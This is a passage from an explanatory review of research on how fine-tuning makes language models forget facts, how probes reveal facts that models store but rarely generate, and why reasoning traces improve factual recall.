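| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results rule out a guessing habit that spreads equally to every question, but not one that spreads only to similar questions. A model could learn to guess about strings that begin with "Loc_" and still treat Milan normally. Another measurement supports interference more directly. The model's internal representations of real places drifted by about 11% when it trained on city-like names, compared with 5% when it trained on identifiers. Self-distillation kept the drift near 5% even with city-like names.

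Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory, a single store that links a vector for each subject (its key) to a vector for its answer. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the update also changes its scores for other places. For a real place such as Milan, the change in the score of a possible answer *y* is:

change = *η* × ⟨*u<sub>y</sub>*, *u*<sub>Greece</sub> − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k*<sub>Bergadena</sub>, *k*<sub>Milan</sub>⟩

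Here *η* is the learning rate, each *u* is an answer's vector, *ū* is the average answer vector weighted by the model's current probabilities, and each *k* is a place's key. Angle brackets denote the dot product, which measures how much two vectors overlap. The middle term determines which answers gain or lose, and the last determines how strongly the update affects Milan. If the keys overlap a lot, "Greece" gains on "Italy" as the answer for Milan and can overtake it after enough such updates. In the full account, the risk of forgetting a fact grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with it, and is lower when the correct answer starts with a larger lead.

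The account correctly ranks the four types of name, but it works less well when the number of facts differs. If the measured similarities are used as overlaps, a million identifiers give a total of at least 200,000 (a million times 0.45²), while 10,000 city-like names give at most 10,000. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, but they cause a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names. Either cosine similarity is a poor measure of the relevant overlap or the account is missing something. The account also assumes that keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, although the team's measurements show that they move. The researchers present it as a qualitative model that predicts orderings rather than amounts.

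Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), an independent group, reached a partly different explanation in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people with birth years, death years, majors and universities, and taught a model the facts for 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on unfamiliar birth years and familiar facts of the other types. Its accuracy on known birth years was 25.2%, compared with 54.9% after training on familiar facts alone, while accuracy on death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%. Even a few unfamiliar facts seriously harmed accuracy if the training set had no familiar ones of the same type.

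They found that the model's attention to the person's name in the question had fallen, and that holding its attention outputs steady reduced the errors. But reduced attention to names can't be the whole explanation, because on a test of real-world facts the same constraint improved accuracy even though attention to names fell further.

Dang and colleagues also found that the harm depended more on similar wording than on similar meaning. Training on unfamiliar facts reduced accuracy by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording and a different meaning, but by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. This qualifies the 2026 paper's claim that "semantic" overlap causes the interference. "Bergadena" resembles real city names in both spelling and apparent meaning, so the experiment can't separate the two. The 2026 experiments also used the same question wording throughout, so they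 couldn't detect this effect of wording.

Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, puts a small batch of known facts at the end of training. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples throughout training worked less well. The batch didn't include the test facts, and it helped even with types of fact it left out. Many of the old facts must therefore have survived in the weights even while the model failed to produce them. Kaplan and colleagues also raise the possibility that some of what they call forgetting is a failure of recall.

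## Facts that models store but fail to say

A model that gets a question wrong after fine-tuning may still store the fact, and its answers alone can't show whether it does. Researchers can also examine its internal states, the vectors that each layer computes as it processes text. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, on these states to predict whether an answer is correct. The signs of correctness were mostly in a few specific tokens, and probes that used those tokens detected errors better. Probes trained on one dataset did not generalize to others, so the models don't seem to have a single general signal for truth.

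The team also used a probe to choose among 30 answers sampled from a model. The probe could pick the right answer to some questions that the model usually got wrong. On the project's website, Orgad and colleagues say this "hints" that the model knows the answer.

Detecting that a model's answer is wrong does not show that the model stores the right one. Suppose a model has no information about a woman named Brenda Johnston and guesses that she comes from Portland. A probe might detect that this is a guess, but it would not reveal her real birthplace. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on something it associates with the subject. In Llama 3, detectors separated guesses like the Portland one from correct answers with a ROC-AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. The range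 was only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors that came from a strong but misleading association, such as the statement that Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

Probes also pick up how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues predicted one model's correctness from another model's internal states, and in most cases this worked about as well as using the model's own. The model's own states were about 5% better on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, so they contain a little information about the answer that the other model's states lack.

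### Defining hidden knowledge

*Inside-Out* avoids much of this problem by comparing answers to the same question. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collect correct answers in various wordings, along with plausible wrong ones, and pair every correct answer with every wrong one. A scoring method then gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is:

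*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

A *K* of 1 means perfect knowledge. The full definition averages *K* over different phrasings of the question, but the experiment used one phrasing to save compute.

External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can also use its internal states. A model has **hidden knowledge** of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score, by a statistically significant margin. The researchers used a linear probe as the internal score and tested three external ones:

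- **Answer probability** is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so it measures how likely the model is to generate the answer.
- **Length-adjusted probability** is the geometric mean of the same token probabilities, which avoids penalizing long names.
- **P(True)** is the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when asked to judge it.

One test question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six candidate answers.

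| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
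| ***K*** | | **0.375** | **0.25** | **0.625** | **1** |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The model rates "Volvo" as more probable than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" as more probable than none, so *K* is 3/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones. It scores even "Volvo Buses" below 0.5, so an error detector with a cutoff of 0.5 would reject every candidate. The model never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

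### The *Inside-Out* experiment

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 64% of questions, the sample didn't include the answer from the database, so they added it. They used Qwen 2.5 14B, a larger model from a different family, to judge which answers were correct. Exact matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct wordings.

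The probe gave a higher average *K* than any external score for all three models and all four relations. The relative gap between the probe and the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A 40% gap could mean a *K* of 0.7 by the probe and 0.5 by the best external score. P(True) was always the best external score, which means that the models were better at recognizing correct answers than at generating them.

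For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. That share fell to 7.2% when the true answer was also required to have a probability below 1%.

The probe was less useful for improving answers. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly. Choosing the sample with the highest answer probability raised accuracy to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. Accuracy with the probe reached 32.0% when the true answer was added to the samples whenever it was missing, but a real system has no way to add it. At least one sample was correct for 44.3% of questions, so the probe often failed to pick a correct answer that was available.

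### Objections to the result

The probe learned from 2,000 questions with labeled answers, so it could have learned facts that the model lacked. To guard against this, Gekhman and his co-authors removed every test question from the training set. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody was the subject of a question in one set and the answer to a question in the other. Halving the training data barely changed the probe's performance, which would be surprising if it relied on memorized facts.

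A probe could also learn which answers are common. The filters don't exclude shared answers, so a record label that is correct for many musicians in the training questions may also be correct for many in the test questions. This can't explain the whole result, because the gap also appeared for spouses, who are rarely the answer to more than one question.

The team trained the probe on questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each question with that correct answer and a wrong one sampled at high temperature. If the training set had instead mixed correct answers to familiar questions with wrong answers to unfamiliar ones, the probe might have learned to recognize familiar questions rather than correct answers.

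This choice may have taught the probe to prefer the database's style of name, because all the correct training answers matched the database's wording exactly. Such a preference would favor the true answers that the researchers added by hand. The external scores don't test for this, because they all come from the model's probabilities. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that the concern is realistic. When models wrote conclusions to logic problems, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

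Three external scores may also be too few. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and a better prompt might improve P(True). The comparison was also uneven, because only the probe was trained on labeled data.

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, and it answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a ROC-AUC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with a ROC-AUC of 0.89. Moving the cutoff between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage in ROC-AUC was only 0.008.

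That argument applies only partly to *Inside-Out*. *K* depends only on the order of the answers, which moving a cutoff doesn't change. P(True) already compares the model's scores for "correct" and "incorrect", and the probe still beat it. The logic and maze problems that Villuri and colleagues used may also differ from factual recall. But their results suggest that part of the 40% gap might disappear with stronger external scores.

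### Why reasoning helps with simple questions

If a model stores facts that it rarely generates, it might state them more often if it wrote a reasoning trace before answering. Reasoning traces are useful in mathematics because each step builds on the last. It is less obvious why they should help with a question such as who wrote a particular book.

*Thinking to Recall* tests Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. Each can run with reasoning on or off, so the stored facts are the same in both conditions. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and dataset, and the gain often grew with *k*. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, the gain should shrink as *k* grows, because more samples would also produce those answers without reasoning.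 But 100 samples are too few to distinguish an answer the model can't produce from one it produces once in a thousand attempts.

Breaking questions into steps doesn't explain the gain from reasoning. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified need only one step, and reasoning helped no more on questions labeled as complex than on the others. Few questions had that label, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

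The researchers first tested extra computation as an explanation. A model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so more text before the answer allows more processing. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. To check whether reasoning mode alone caused the gain, they also tried a single "Let me think." in that mode. The longer filler produced higher accuracy, which supports the computation explanation. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased with filler length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

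Ordinary reasoning still did better than any amount of filler, but the difference was small on single answers. It scored 27.9% on 975 of the 1,000 SimpleQA Verified questions, so filler alone provided most of the improvement in accuracy.

The second explanation is **factual priming**, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. The researchers used another model to extract the facts from each trace, then removed anything already in the question and any statement that gave away either the correct answer or the one the model had chosen. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash did considerably better when given the remaining facts than when given meaningless text of similar length. The facts still helped after a stricter filter removed every mention of the answer.

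With reasoning off, the model answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when it was given that list without the tenth king, but it named the seventh king when given filler of the same length instead. This example may overstate the role of association, because a model given the first nine kings only has to continue the list.

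### False facts in reasoning traces

A model can also recall related facts incorrectly. The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Difficult questions could cause both false facts in the traces and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. They plotted accuracy after traces with false facts against accuracy after traces without them, using questions with at least ten of each. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86; equal accuracy would give a slope of 1. The slopes are weaker evidence than they appear, because random error in rates based on as few as ten traces also flattens a line. Even a real difference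 wouldn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since both could come from the same failed attempt at recall. Inserting false facts into otherwise identical traces would be a more direct test.

The team also simulated a system that keeps only the better traces. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 27.9% to 30.2% with traces that contained facts, and to 31.3% with traces whose facts were all correct. On EntityQuestions it rose from 56.9% to 59.8%. Checking the facts requires web search, which a system could use to look up the answer itself. The result is more useful for training, where developers could reward traces that contain true facts.

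*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested a simpler reward that depends on the final answer and its format. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions. Accuracy also rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, so the model had learned more than the training answers. The increase on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not statistically significant. The reasoning traces were slightly longer but not clearly better, and the trained model often just stated the right answer sooner. Training can therefore improve recall without producing the chains of related facts that *Thinking to Recall* describes.

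### Missing facts and failed recall

*Inside-Out* needs access to a model's internal states, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Calderon and colleagues instead use only a model's answers to test whether it has stored a fact, drawing on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They show the model the text that comes before a fact, typically about 100 words, and ask it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If more than half of eight responses to either task are correct, the fact counts as stored. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it also passes four questions without the surrounding text. Two are in the fact's original direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two are in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

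GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. By reasoning, reasoning models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they didn't appear to store. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5% of facts from popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from rarely visited pages, compared with 84.6% of those from popular pages.

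The definitions exaggerate the contrast, because a fact counts as stored after one success but as known only after four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would appear to store 99% of facts (1 − 0.1<sup>2</sup>) and know only 66% (0.9<sup>4</sup>). Real tests of the same fact aren't independent, so the exaggeration should be smaller. The results on reverse questions are harder to explain this way. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, but reverse questions were no harder when the models could choose from a list of answers.

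Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge may consist of facts that a model would state if given the right context. If so, researchers can find such facts by examining the model's internal states, by writing a better prompt, or by having the model produce a reasoning trace.

### What the label Unknown means

These results suggest that models store some of the facts that SliCK labels Unknown. SliCK applies that label when a model never answers correctly in 170 sampled attempts, but the probe in *Inside-Out* sometimes ranked a true answer first when it did not appear in 1,000 samples. If models do store some of these facts, the label means that the model can't produce the fact under ordinary questioning, and some of the "new" facts in the fine-tuning experiments were not entirely new.

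Gekhman and colleagues measured at most 3.2% accuracy on Unknown test questions after fine-tuning, which suggests that such facts were few or very hard to reach. If many had been easy to reach, practice at answering similar questions should have raised accuracy further. But accuracy measures only a model's answers, so a low score can't rule out facts that only a probe would detect. The two studies also used different models and mostly different relations, so the 9% from *Inside-Out* isn't an estimate of how many Unknown facts the model in the 2024 study stored.

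*HACK* (2025) leaves the same uncertainty, because it counted a fact as missing if a model gave no correct answer in six attempts. Adi Simhi was the first author and Gekhman was one of nine co-authors. Adjusting the models' internal states corrected 13% to 21% of TriviaQA errors on facts that the models were shown to store, but also 5% to 7% of errors on supposedly missing facts. The corrections in the second group could be lucky guesses, or they could be stored facts that six attempts had failed to find.

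Running the *Inside-Out* probe on facts that SliCK labels Unknown would test the inference directly. Searching the training data for those facts could provide a separate check, because a model is unlikely to have stored a fact that its training text never mentioned. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge to their training data, notes that studies of what models know rarely make this check.
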